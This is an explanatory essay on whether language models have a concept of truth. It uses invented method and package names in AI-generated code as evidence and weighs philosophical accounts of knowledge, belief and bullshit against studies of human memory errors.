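# Do Language Models Have a Concept of Truth? The Evidence from Invented Functions and Packages in Generated Code

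## What the question means, and how a line of code can be true or false

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write computer code, and some of that code refers to things that do not exist. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a paper on checking such code automatically, describes a case from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Android had replaced an old way of declaring what kind of sound an app plays, and a model had to update a program to match. The new way requires an object of the class AudioAttributes. (A class is a template for objects, and a method is a function that belongs to a class.) In the connecting code, the model called a method named `setStreamType` on AudioAttributes. A programmer would expect a method with that name, but AudioAttributes doesn't have one. According to the paper, an older class, AudioManager,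 does.

Researchers call the bad line a hallucination, meaning a false or baseless output in the same form as a correct one. *Delulu* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for detecting hallucinations in code. It created test items by instructing the model Claude Sonnet to replace the name of a method called in a piece of code with an invented but plausible one, and to leave everything else alone. Only someone who knows the library, or looks it up, can tell the original from the altered version.

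Some people conclude from such cases that language models have no concept of truth. Others point to experiments in which a model's internal states differ between true and false statements. Both sides need to explain what a concept of truth would be, and how code, which consists of instructions, can be true or false.

### How a language model produces code

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be whole words or parts of words. In its basic training, called next-token prediction, the model receives part of a document and computes a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the token that did come next more probable. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the training text often runs to trillions of words and includes code. To write, the trained model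 computes the probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After `import numpy as` it will very probably write `np`, because programmers nearly always do.

After this training, a model continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, first on sample requests with good answers, then on people's ratings of the model's own answers and, for code, often on automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests. The difference between these methods is relevant to invented names because, as Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, training on sample answers gives no explicit signal about what the model must not write, whereas training on ratings includes negative feedback.

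The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called internal activations, and revises the list at each layer using the surrounding tokens. Researchers can record and alter these activations, and can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as truth from them.

Unless someone has connected the model to a search tool or to a machine that runs its code, it looks nothing up, and it produces an invented method name by the same kind of computation as a real one. To conclude from this that a model only predicts tokens is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

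### What a piece of code refers to

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of code written by other people, from a registry, a public list in which each package has its own name. Python's registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. A package contains modules, which a program loads with an import line. A module contains functions, each of which does a particular job, and a function has parameters, the named settings that a programmer fills in when calling it. All of these names are code references, and a line of code fails if a name in it refers to something that doesn't exist.

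A line of code such as `import yaml` is an instruction to the computer, so it is neither true nor false, but the assumption behind it can be. "Shut the cellar window" makes sense only if the cellar has a window, and `import yaml` works only if there is a module named `yaml`. A code reference is correct when the thing it names exists under that name and in the place where the code looks for it. This requires less than a true belief or an honest assertion, since a model that writes an import line has not said that the module exists. However, anyone can usually check whether the reference is correct.

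The place matters as much as the name. YAML is a format for data files, and Python programmers commonly read it with a package named PyYAML. The quick example on PyYAML's own page begins with `import yaml`. So the package has one name and the module another, and a name that is right in one line is wrong in the next (`pip` is Python's installer):

| Line of code | Where the computer looks | Is the reference correct? |
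|---|---|---|
| `import yaml` | Modules on this computer | Yes, once PyYAML is there |
| `pip install PyYAML` | The PyPI registry | Yes |
| `pip install yaml` | The PyPI registry | No, PyYAML has a different name there |

Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, found mismatches between import names and package names when they gave six models 112 Python questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and looked up the imported names on PyPI. PyPI had no packages named `yaml`, `cv2` (the package is opencv-python) or `dateutil` (python-dateutil), but the import lines were correct. Only 5 of the 24 answers with such a mismatch included an install command.

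The mismatch is normal in Python. *Distribution package vs. import package*, a page in the Python Packaging User Guide, explains that PyPI does not enforce any relation between the two names. Its example is the image library Pillow, which programs import as `PIL` because Pillow began as an offshoot of an older library of that name. The guide warns against installing a package called `foo` just because some code imports `foo`, since it may be an unintended or even malicious package. An install command can therefore succeed but fetch the wrong package. Programs import scikit-learn as `sklearn`, and that name has its own entry on PyPI, but Latendresse and colleagues found the entry deprecated.

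Counts of invented packages have to distinguish import names from package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that across five recent models, 3.6 to 5.0% of package mentions were hallucinations, meaning that they referred to packages that do not exist in the registry. Earlier versions of the paper had treated import names as package names. When Churilov checked again, 26 of the 121 Python names that all five models had supposedly invented came only from correct import lines. Under the corrected rule, a name that occurs only in import lines does not count as a hallucination if it maps to an existing package. A name that a model has told someone to install even once remains a candidate, because the installer fetches whatever is registered under exactly that name.

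Whether a reference is correct also depends on the date. Churilov judges each name as of the moment the model wrote it, so registering a package a month later does not make the earlier reference correct. In a similar case outside code, Willison (2025) describes how ChatGPT kept sending people to the music service Soundslice to import guitar tablature typed as plain text. Soundslice had no such feature, but so many users tried to use it that the company built one. ChatGPT's claim became true, though its reasons for making the claim need not have changed.

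Some names are not listed in any registry. In an example from *Hierarchical Context Pruning* (2024), a model completing a web application wrote `session.generate(...)`, but the method in the project's own class was `session.respond_multi(...)`. A reader could find the mistake only by checking the project's code. Other names are deliberate placeholders. Latendresse and colleagues found models writing `some_module` for the user to replace, which should not count as a falsehood.

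### Inventions, bugs and slips of grammar

Code often fails even though every name in it is real. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) usefully distinguish hallucinations from other errors. They start from a textbook definition of hallucination as a response unfaithful to the facts of the world. For code, they take those facts to be the existing libraries and their interfaces, together with any context the user has supplied. A code hallucination is then a library, function or parameter that does not exist, or a use that conflicts with what the library explicitly defines, such as passing it the wrong type of data. They summarize this as "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed". One of their examples gives scikit-learn's word counter, `CountVectorizer`, a parameter named `punctuation_pattern`,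 which it does not have. They treat syntax errors separately because these break the rules of the programming language itself, and compare them to mistakes in grammar.

*NovelAPIBench* (2026) lists failures by a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, that show the difference:

| What the model wrote | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| `ndimage.black_tophat(traces, structure=structure, axis=1)` | The function exists but has no parameter `axis` | Invented parameter |
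| A `return` outside any function | Python's grammar forbids it | Syntax error |
| `df[parsed]`, where `parsed` is a set | The library call worked, but a set cannot serve as an index to the table | Logic bug |

The invented parameter and the logic bug both produce a TypeError. Error messages are therefore a rough guide to invention, which makes the count by Miranda-Pena and colleagues less sound than the definition. They automatically count four types of error, including TypeError. Another of the four, ModuleNotFoundError, occurs both when a module doesn't exist and when a real one isn't installed on the test machine. When they inspected 600 cases by hand, they traced more than a third of those from two of their three benchmarks to unclear tasks.

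Gao and colleagues use a broader definition of hallucination that includes code inconsistent with what the user intended. This would count almost any program that runs but computes the wrong thing as a hallucination. They also list distinguishing hallucinations from ordinary mistakes as an unsolved problem. The narrower definition is better for a question about truth, because whether a function exists is a matter of fact, while a logic bug can have many causes.

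Not every failure that involves a library comes from naming something that does not exist. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) distinguishes among calls to a function that does not exist, calls to the right function with the wrong arguments, and calls that refer to a real function but the wrong one for the job. *Hallucination Inspector* also distinguishes methods that exist nowhere from real methods attached to the wrong object, as in the Android case. Both kinds of method fail, but a misplaced one looks more like a confusion of two real things.

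### Four senses of "having a concept of truth"

People who argue over whether models have a concept of truth are often arguing over different things. At least four go under that name:

1. *Reliable output*: what the system puts out is, nearly always, true.
2. *Truth representation*: some internal state of the system differs systematically between true and false statements.
3. *Truth-guided output*: that state steers what the system puts out, so that it tends to assert what the state marks as true and would assert something else if the state were different.
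4. *Grasp of truth as a standard*: the system understands that a claim answers to how things are and can be mistaken whatever anyone says.

A thermometer reliably shows the right temperature, but it has none of the rest. It doesn't process statements, so no part of it could differ between true statements and false ones.

Suppose a database holds a thousand statements about software, and a clerk has correctly marked each one "true" or "false" in a separate column. That column is a truth representation. If the program that prints the answers never reads the column, its output is not truth-guided, and it will print statements that the database marks as false. Similarly, a press officer may know that a product is faulty but read out the company's denial anyway, so her knowledge has no effect on what she says. A liar's knowledge does affect what he says, because he uses it to avoid telling the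 truth.

If a database prints only the statements a clerk has marked "true", its output is truth-guided, but it still has no grasp of truth as a standard. If the clerk marks a false statement "true", the database will print it, and nothing in the database amounts to understanding that the marks have to match something beyond the marks themselves.

Philosophers of mind have worked on the middle of this list for decades. Millière and Buckner report that theories of representation have converged on two conditions. An internal state must reliably carry information about a thing, and the system must use that information in its further processing and behaviour. The first condition corresponds roughly to truth representation, and the second to truth-guided output. On this strict view, a state is not a representation if the system never uses the information it carries. Machine-learning researchers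 often use the word more loosely, for any internal pattern that correlates with a feature of the input, and this report's term "truth representation" follows their usage.

Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong. In their example, a frog has an internal state that is triggered by flies and occasionally by a bee. If the state's function is to detect flies, it is wrong when a bee triggers it. This still falls well short of grasping truth as a standard, since the state can be wrong even if the frog has no notion of error.

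The four senses also don't form a hierarchy in which each requires the ones below it. Someone can understand what it is for a claim to be true and still be wrong about most of chemistry. In the Android case, the call to `setStreamType` is therefore direct evidence only against reliable output, for one model on one task. Concluding that the model lacks a truth representation, or a grasp of truth as a standard, takes further argument, because a programmer with both could have misremembered the function and typed the same line.

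There are three competing views on whether language models have a concept of truth. The first is that they have none. They reproduce the ways people write, and their output is true only to the extent that the patterns they learned happen to make it so. The second, its main rival, is that models do represent truth internally, and that they invent names because of gaps in what they have learned or because they fail to use information already present in their internal states. The third is that a concept of truth is a bundle of abilities that a system can have in part, and more fully in some subjects than in others, so the question has no single yes-or-no answer.

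## How people track truth, and where they fail to

People have a concept of truth if anything does, yet they misremember names and make up explanations. A test can show that language models lack this concept only if people pass it. Philosophers have proposed several candidate tests, most about how a belief depends on the facts and one about what it takes to have a belief at all.

### Nozick's two conditionals

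An old theory holds that to know something is to believe it truly and with justification. But a well-justified belief can be true by luck, as when someone reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to rule out such luck in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In the summary by the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person S knows a proposition p when four conditions hold:

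1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

A belief that meets conditions 3 and 4 follows the facts, which Nozick called tracking the truth. Condition 3 depends on what S would believe if p were false and everything else were as close as possible to the real situation. Condition 4 requires that S would still believe p if other things had been slightly different, so it is not redundant even though p is already true.

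Suppose a programmer, Maya, remembers that Python lists have a method named `append`. She has read the documentation and used the method hundreds of times. If Python's designers had named it `add`, as they did for sets, the documentation would have listed `add`, her calls to `append` would have crashed, and she would not believe that lists have an `append` method. She would still have learned `append` from another textbook, so she meets both conditions.

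Her colleague Tom knows the language Java, where strings (pieces of text) have a method named `startsWith`. He has never looked up Python's string methods, but he assumes that Python has the same one in lower case. It does, so his belief in `startswith` is true, but he would still hold it if Python's designers had chosen `beginswith`, so he fails condition 3. The same habit leads him to believe wrongly that Python strings have a `contains` method, as Java strings do. Tom can write a line of code as correct as Maya's, and may be just as confident, but only her belief tracks the truth.

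A belief can also fail condition 4 alone. Suppose a library gained a function last week and Maya happened to read the announcement. If the function had not been added, there would have been no announcement and she would not have believed in it. But according to most tutorials, the library still has no such function, and she would have trusted any of them over the announcement. She could easily have read one, and then she would not have believed that the function exists, even though it does.

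Nozick had to refine his conditions to handle cases like that of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was well, so she would believe it anyway. She fails condition 3, although she plainly knows he is well. Nozick's solution was to hold the method fixed. If the grandson were ill and she judged by looking at him, she would not believe he was well. Likewise, a programmer who has just found a method in the documentation knows that it exists, even if she would have guessed the same name without looking. One can also apply Nozick's test to a language model by asking whether it would still write a package name if the package did not exist.

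### Safety and reliability

Ernest Sosa proposed a different condition, safety, in *How to Defeat Opposition to Moore* (1999). A belief is safe if the person would hold it only if it were true or, put loosely, if it could not easily have been wrong. Safety resembles condition 3 turned round, but a belief can meet one condition and fail the other, because condition 3 concerns the nearest situation in which the belief is false, however remote, while safety concerns only situations close to the real one.

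Suppose Maya believes that the web page she is reading is not a perfect forgery of Python's documentation. She would believe this even if it were one, so by Nozick's conditions she doesn't know that it isn't. But nobody is forging Python's documentation, so she could not easily be wrong, and her belief is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* treats this kind of case as the main advantage of safety, because safety preserves closure, the principle that people can know what they deduce from things they know. Nozick's conditions violate closure. Under them, Maya can know that the page is genuine, because if it weren't, it would most likely be a blog that looks quite different. But she can't know that it isn't a perfect forgery, even though this follows from its being genuine.

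Safety can be too weak a test to rule out guesses. Suppose Python's designers were never likely to choose any name but `startswith`. Then Tom's belief in that name could not easily have been false, so it is safe even though he guessed. Some philosophers therefore also consider the other beliefs that a person forms in the same way about similar matters. Tom's false belief in `contains` then counts against his true belief in `startswith`. This seems to me the right verdict on Tom, but it is a verdict on the habit that produced his belief rather than on his belief about one name.

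Alvin Goldman argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified when the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning do so, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls this global reliability, which is a process's success across its many uses, and contrasts it with the local reliability that Nozick's conditions test.

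Suppose the maintainers of a library planned to rename a function last night but cancelled at the last minute. Maya, who was offline and unaware of the plan, correctly remembers the existing name. Had the change gone ahead, she would still believe in that name, so her belief fails condition 3. It is justified by Goldman's standard, because her memory for names is good. These verdicts are compatible because Goldman was analysing justification, which is only part of knowledge. He also accepted that reliable processes sometimes produce errors, so a programmer can be wrong about a function and still be justified in her belief.

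Goldman acknowledged that it is hard to decide what counts as one process. Tom's habit has a different success rate depending on whether we describe it as guessing, guessing Python names from Java names, or guessing the names of common string methods. Goldman had no precise rule for choosing among such descriptions. Any figure for a language model's reliability raises the same problem, since a model can have very different error rates when "writing code" and when "naming an obscure package".

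He also considered a world in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable there, but it hardly seems to justify a belief. He suggested, among other things, judging a process only in surroundings that nobody has arranged to fit the beliefs it produces. Soundslice did something similar to the demon when it built a feature that ChatGPT had wrongly said it offered. This made the claim true, but ChatGPT became no better at tracking what the product could do.

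None of these conditions requires the believer to understand what truth is. Goldman allowed that someone can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified, for instance when she has long forgotten the evidence. Adams (2017) describes tracking as belief based on reasons that would not hold if the belief were false, which doesn't require the believer to think about truth either. Donald Davidson argued, however, that having beliefs already requires grasping truth as a standard. If he is right, a creature without that grasp cannot track truth in these ways, because it has no beliefs.

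### Davidson on belief and the possibility of error

In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. He developed the argument in *Rational Animals*, starting from a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree nearby, and Davidson could make little sense of asking whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. He argued that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water.

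His main argument concerns a coin. Suppose he believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. He is surprised. The steps from there are:

1. Something can startle a creature that has no beliefs, but surprise requires awareness of a contrast between what one believed and what one now finds.
2. To be aware of the contrast is to believe that the earlier belief was false, and this requires the concept of belief.
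3. A belief is a state that can be true or false, so whoever has the concept of belief has the concept of objective truth, of how things are whatever anyone believes.
4. Nobody can have the general stock of beliefs that any belief needs without being open to such surprises.

Davidson argued that every believer has a concept of truth. He meant that people must be able to think about their beliefs, not that they constantly do so. If he was right, a system without that concept has no beliefs at all, and so no false beliefs about functions.

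Davidson then argued that the concept requires language. Someone bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but would need a bearing from a second place to work out its distance. Similarly, he suggested, two creatures get the idea of an objective world by responding to the same thing and communicating about it. He admitted that he did not know how to show that this was the only way to get that idea. He also held that a thinker must above all be able to interpret other people's speech and thoughts, not just produce sentences.

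Infants and animals are an obvious objection to the view that a concept of belief requires language. In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), Adina Roskies cites an experiment by Karen Wynn with infants as young as five months. Wynn placed a toy behind a screen, added a second, and then lowered the screen to reveal either two toys or only one. The infants looked longer when they saw only one, the unexpected result. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected results, so a capacity for language that hasn't yet developed can't explain all such findings. Roskies argues that if surprise is evidence of a concept of belief, then creatures without language have that concept.

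She also considers a more demanding sense, in which having the concept means being able to recognize that someone else's belief is false. Many developmental psychologists think children can't do this until about four. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs.

Davidson's *Rational Animals* suggests a reply. A creature can tell things apart, learn from experience and react to new cases without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true. On this view, an infant's long look may show only that something has startled it. Davidson granted that attributing beliefs to animals is often the best way we have to explain their behaviour. But someone who knew no engineering might have no better explanation of a heat-seeking missile than that it wanted to hit the plane, and that explanation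 would be wrong. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, defends a weaker reading, in which Davidson held only that we could never confirm that creatures without language think.

The experiments weaken the link to language, which was already the weakest part of the argument, but they do less to weaken the link between belief and the possibility of error. Roskies suggests that an infant may count as having a concept of reality if it compares its expectation with what it sees and trusts what it sees. A spam filter that adjusts its settings after a user moves a message out of the spam folder would nearly meet this low standard, yet few people would say the filter understood that it had been mistaken.

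Davidson left open whether computers are prevented from being rational only by their origin. Language models make this question harder to set aside because they produce fluent language, but it is unclear whether they grasp the difference between belief and fact.

### The sense of not knowing

Davidson's surprise comes after a person discovers that a belief is false, but people often have some sense of whether they know something before they check. In *Memory and the Feeling-of-Knowing Experience*, J. T. Hart (1965) asked students general-knowledge questions. When they could not produce an answer, they judged whether they knew it well enough to recognize it. Hart then gave them the same questions as a multiple-choice test. They chose correctly more often when they had felt that they knew the answer, so the feeling carried information about memories they could not retrieve.

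But the feeling can mislead. In *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), Asher Koriat had people memorize short strings of letters and later recall what they could. Their feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters that came to mind, whether or not the letters were right. Koriat concluded that people judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind, rather than by inspecting memory directly. This could explain Tom's confidence, since a plausible method name comes to him at once.

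### Misplaced memories and invented reasons

People also have to work out where a memory came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. In *Fact and Fantasy* (1979), Marcia Johnson, Carol Raye and colleagues tested how well people separate what they have seen from what they have imagined. They varied how often participants saw and imagined pictures of objects, then asked them to estimate how often they had seen each one. The more often participants had imagined a picture, the more often they thought they had seen it, especially if they were good at forming mental images. A programmer could similarly believe she remembers a method name from the documentation when she actually thought it up herself.

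Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott studied a human error that more closely resembles inventing names in code. For *Creating False Memories* (1995), they read people lists of related words. One list included "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep". In their second experiment, participants recalled the missing word for 55% of the lists, and on a later test they often reported a distinct memory of hearing it. "Sleep" is a real word that was not on the list, much as `setStreamType` is a real method that does not belong to AudioAttributes.

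People also claim to know terms that refer to nothing. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked participants how well they knew 15 personal finance terms. The researchers had made up three of them, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". Many participants claimed some knowledge of the invented terms, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more.

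Confabulation is a false account given without meaning to deceive. Doctors first described it in patients with memory disorders, but healthy people do something similar. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

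The people in these experiments had a concept of truth. They understood what it meant for a word to have been on the list, and they could have accepted a correction from the experimenter's copy. So confident errors alone can't show that a language model lacks the concept. The similarity between the model's errors and theirs doesn't show that it has the concept either, because similar errors can have different causes.

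### What people have that next-token prediction may lack

People who track truth have several kinds of help. The comparison below concerns next-token prediction alone, before post-training and without tools that check code.

| What people have | What is settled about next-token prediction | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The model reads text. It sees nothing and runs no code. | Whether text by people who did see and run things can take the place of perception |
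| Correction by others | Training adjusts the model towards the token in the document, even if the document is wrong. | Whether predicting many documents well requires separating true claims from false ones |
| Stakes | The training penalty depends on the probability of the actual next token, and not on any harm an error would do. | Whether a concept of truth requires that anything be at stake |
| A sense of not knowing | The model outputs probabilities for tokens, with no separate report on whether it knows. | Whether its internal states carry such a signal anyway |

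A language model's lack of perception matters less for code than for most subjects. A text about the weather in Lisbon only describes the weather, but a library's source code determines which functions that version of the library contains. Training on the source code therefore exposes a model to the functions themselves, not just to descriptions of them. The training data may still contain an old version, or include the relevant file too rarely for the model to learn a function's name.

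People and models differ more sharply in how they are corrected. A programmer who uses a name that a library has dropped gets an error message and can fix the line within a minute. When a model is trained on an old tutorial that uses the name, the algorithm makes that name more probable in similar contexts. Newer documents have the opposite effect, but each document still adjusts the model towards what its author wrote. Post-training with automatic tests adds a form of correction that prediction alone does not provide.

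Neither Nozick's conditions nor Goldman's require a believer to have anything at stake. Some critics nonetheless think models lack a concept of truth because they have nothing at stake, and compare their output to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk produced without concern for whether it is true. These critics must mean more by a concept of truth than reliable or truth-tracking belief.

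A sense of not knowing is hard to infer from token probabilities. The words "I don't know" in training documents express the writer's ignorance, so the model learns to predict them where a writer would be ignorant. If every candidate function name has a low probability, the model may have no information about which function exists, or it may have learned that several existing functions would work equally well.

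## The view that language models have no concept of truth

The simplest argument for this view starts from invented names in code:

1. A language model writes names that exist and names that don't with equal fluency.
2. A system with a concept of truth would mark the difference.
3. So the model has no concept of truth.

The first premise holds for the visible text, since the call to `setStreamType` on AudioAttributes looked just like a correct call. The second premise is doubtful because, if marking the difference means showing it in one's words, people often fail to do so too, as Roediger and McDermott's participants did with "sleep".

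One can repair the argument by allowing the mark to be internal, as it is in a liar. This makes the second premise more plausible, but the first must then claim that nothing inside the model separates real names from invented ones. That claim needs evidence, which reading the code can't provide. The evidence would also have to cover names that appeared often in the model's training data, because a model could fail to separate names about which it has learned too little. Similarly, nothing in the mind of Tom, the Java programmer, marks `contains` as false, because he sincerely believes in it.

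The published arguments mostly start from how models work, so they would apply even to a model that never invented a name.

### Prediction without a shared world

Suppose a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a model answers "Neil Armstrong". In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022) argues that the user has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. The model answers the same kind of question when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return with "the Shire". A reader can tell a fact about the world from the wording of a rhyme or an event in a novel, but the model produces all three answers in the same way.

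In code, a programmer can choose almost any short name after `import numpy as`, so `np` is only a custom. But the word after `np.` must name something that NumPy contains. In both places, the model computes which tokens are likely.

Shanahan calls the trained network without any chat software around it the bare-bones model. He argues that it "has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking", because it lacks the means to use these concepts as people do. Even if the model knows which words tend to follow which, knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, anyone who knew that "little" follows "twinkle twinkle" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

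*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the related argument that any implicit beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens in its training data. On this account, a model that writes `startswith` believes at most that this name often appears in similar contexts, and has no beliefs about Python.

A complete chat system does more than the bare-bones model, and Shanahan grants that it makes sense to ask whether such a system has beliefs. For a simple chat system, his answer is still no. When Bob tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, he can look it up, ask someone who knows, or argue the point with her, and they both accept external standards for settling it. Shanahan thinks nothing can have beliefs about the world without this general ability to revise them in light of evidence. The model has "no access to any external reality against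 which its words might be measured", and it can't test its words against the agreement of other speakers either. This resembles Davidson's argument about two creatures responding to the same object, though Davidson was asking whether a creature without language can have beliefs, and Shanahan is asking what is needed for a sentence to express one.

Shanahan considers several ways of meeting the requirement. In his view, post-training on people's ratings changes little, because the model still predicts likely words, though words that raters would approve of are now more likely. Connecting a model to Wikipedia makes talk of belief more compelling, but only for the system as a whole. A system that accepts images may output "dog" because the picture contains a kennel, which tends to accompany dogs. Shanahan doesn't claim that a system built on a language model could never have beliefs.

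Readers nonetheless took him to mean that models are nothing but predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) rejects this interpretation. When he says that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word is not always appropriate for them, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. In his view, the word ordinarily applies to creatures that find things out. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot can't.

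He now describes a hierarchy in which talk of belief needs fewer caveats as a system gains image input, then the ability to take actions such as fetching web pages or running Python code, and finally a body. A coding assistant that runs its own import lines would therefore rank above one that only writes them. This view is closer to treating a concept of truth as a matter of degree than to denying that language models have one.

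The weakest step in the 2022 paper is Shanahan's claim that a model's mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sequences it predicts. A model with no way of checking a statement can still contain states that differ between true and false ones. People who had run the code wrote many of the documents from which the model learned, and correct and incorrect statements may leave different patterns in such text. Inferring from the training objective that the model has no such states would be what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski add, in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), that one could equally call a model a mere number cruncher. Its training objective justifies the richer description "token predictor", and they think similar reasoning justifies a slightly richer one still.

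### Tokens and propositions

In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint without peer review, Mácha gives a different reason for thinking that nothing inside a model separates truth from falsehood. A proposition is what a sentence claims, so "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. Propositions, unlike single words, can be true or false. Mácha argues that models represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no adequate internal representation of propositions. On this view, a model contains nothing that could be true or false, so truth can't constrain what it writes.

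He distinguishes two problems:

- *The truth source problem*: nothing in a model's input reliably marks which statements are true. Training documents contain errors and outdated claims, users can be wrong, and so can the web pages that a search returns.
- *The truth representation problem*: the model has no suitable way to represent a proposition as true or false, even if someone supplies the proposition with a correct label.

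Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. A model trained only on true sentences might still combine their parts into false ones, and a model with a perfect format for facts would still need to be given facts. If a model copies a deleted function from an old tutorial, the error comes from the source, but if it writes a function that no document mentions, Mácha would attribute the error to the lack of representation. He considers the second kind of error typical, though he concedes that this is hard to support with data.

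Mácha's most concrete evidence comes from attempts to correct trained models. In one experiment he cites, researchers edited a model to give Windhoek as the capital of Namibia, and the model became less likely to give Moscow as the capital of Russia. The maintainers of a package registry can change one entry without affecting the others, but Mácha argues that a model has no separate entries of this kind, so correcting one falsehood can produce others. He would like each basic proposition to have its own vector (a list of numbers), which no commercial model provides.

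The experiment shows that models don't store facts separately, but Mácha's thesis requires more than that. He grants that models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. A representation can be spread out and prone to interference and still be a representation, just as Tom knows both Java and Python even though his knowledge of Java interferes with his knowledge of Python. Mácha also rejects the suggestion that a model's middle layers represent propositions, partly because he thinks post-training forms those layers, but basic training already sets the weights of every layer.

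The suggestion about middle layers comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks language models may have beliefs. He argues that post-training rewards true answers, and that even optimal prediction may require generally true beliefs about the world. Mácha replies that "optimal" can mean either most probable or most truthful, and that a true continuation may be less probable than a false one.

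Chalmers also notes that people give many wrong answers, and we don't deny that they have beliefs. Mácha appeals to Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if we take most of them to be true. He says that models produce so many falsehoods that the principle no longer applies to them. His claim is hard to maintain for package names, since at least 95% of the package mentions in Churilov's count referred to packages that exist.

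### Indifference to truth

Other critics focus on what a model's output is for. In *On Bullshit* (1986), Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters from liars. A liar pays attention to the truth to lead people away from it. A bullshitter, such as a student who talks confidently about a book he hasn't read, doesn't care whether his remarks are true as long as he seems to have read it. Some of his remarks may well be true, and he need not deceive anyone about the facts. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints, Frankfurt wrote: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise."

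Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, applied this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They noticed that some of Frankfurt's examples involve no such deception. When Fania Pascal told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over, she was not pretending to know how such a dog feels. They therefore define bullshit as anything a speaker produces with indifference to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and soft bullshit otherwise.

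In "ChatGPT is Bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. They argue that it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they should match what it was designed to do, which is to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. They admit that a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, but a rock, unlike ChatGPT, produces nothing that looks like an assertion.

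Their claim about hard bullshit is more tentative. They argue that if ChatGPT's function of imitating human speech counts as an intention, then it intends to pass for a speaker with beliefs and purposes. They acknowledge that this depends on controversial views about minds. But they think the output can be called hard bullshit even if ChatGPT has no intentions, because the people who make or use it are still trying to mislead the reader.

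On this account, true and false outputs come from the same process. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* says that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". A correct `pip install PyYAML` would then be as much bullshit as an incorrect `pip install yaml`. The article rejects the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a normally reliable form of perception has gone wrong. Invented names can therefore illustrate this view but can't do much to support it, since the same label would apply to a model that made no mistakes.

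### Replies to the bullshit thesis

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, objects that the thesis has implausible implications, drawing on philosophical accounts of what gives a thing its function. Function matters because Hicks, Humphries and Slater infer ChatGPT's indifference to truth from what its makers designed it to do. On one such account, by Larry Wright, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood. If developers keep a version of a coding assistant because its programs pass their tests, then its function arguably includes writing references that work as well as sounding like a person.

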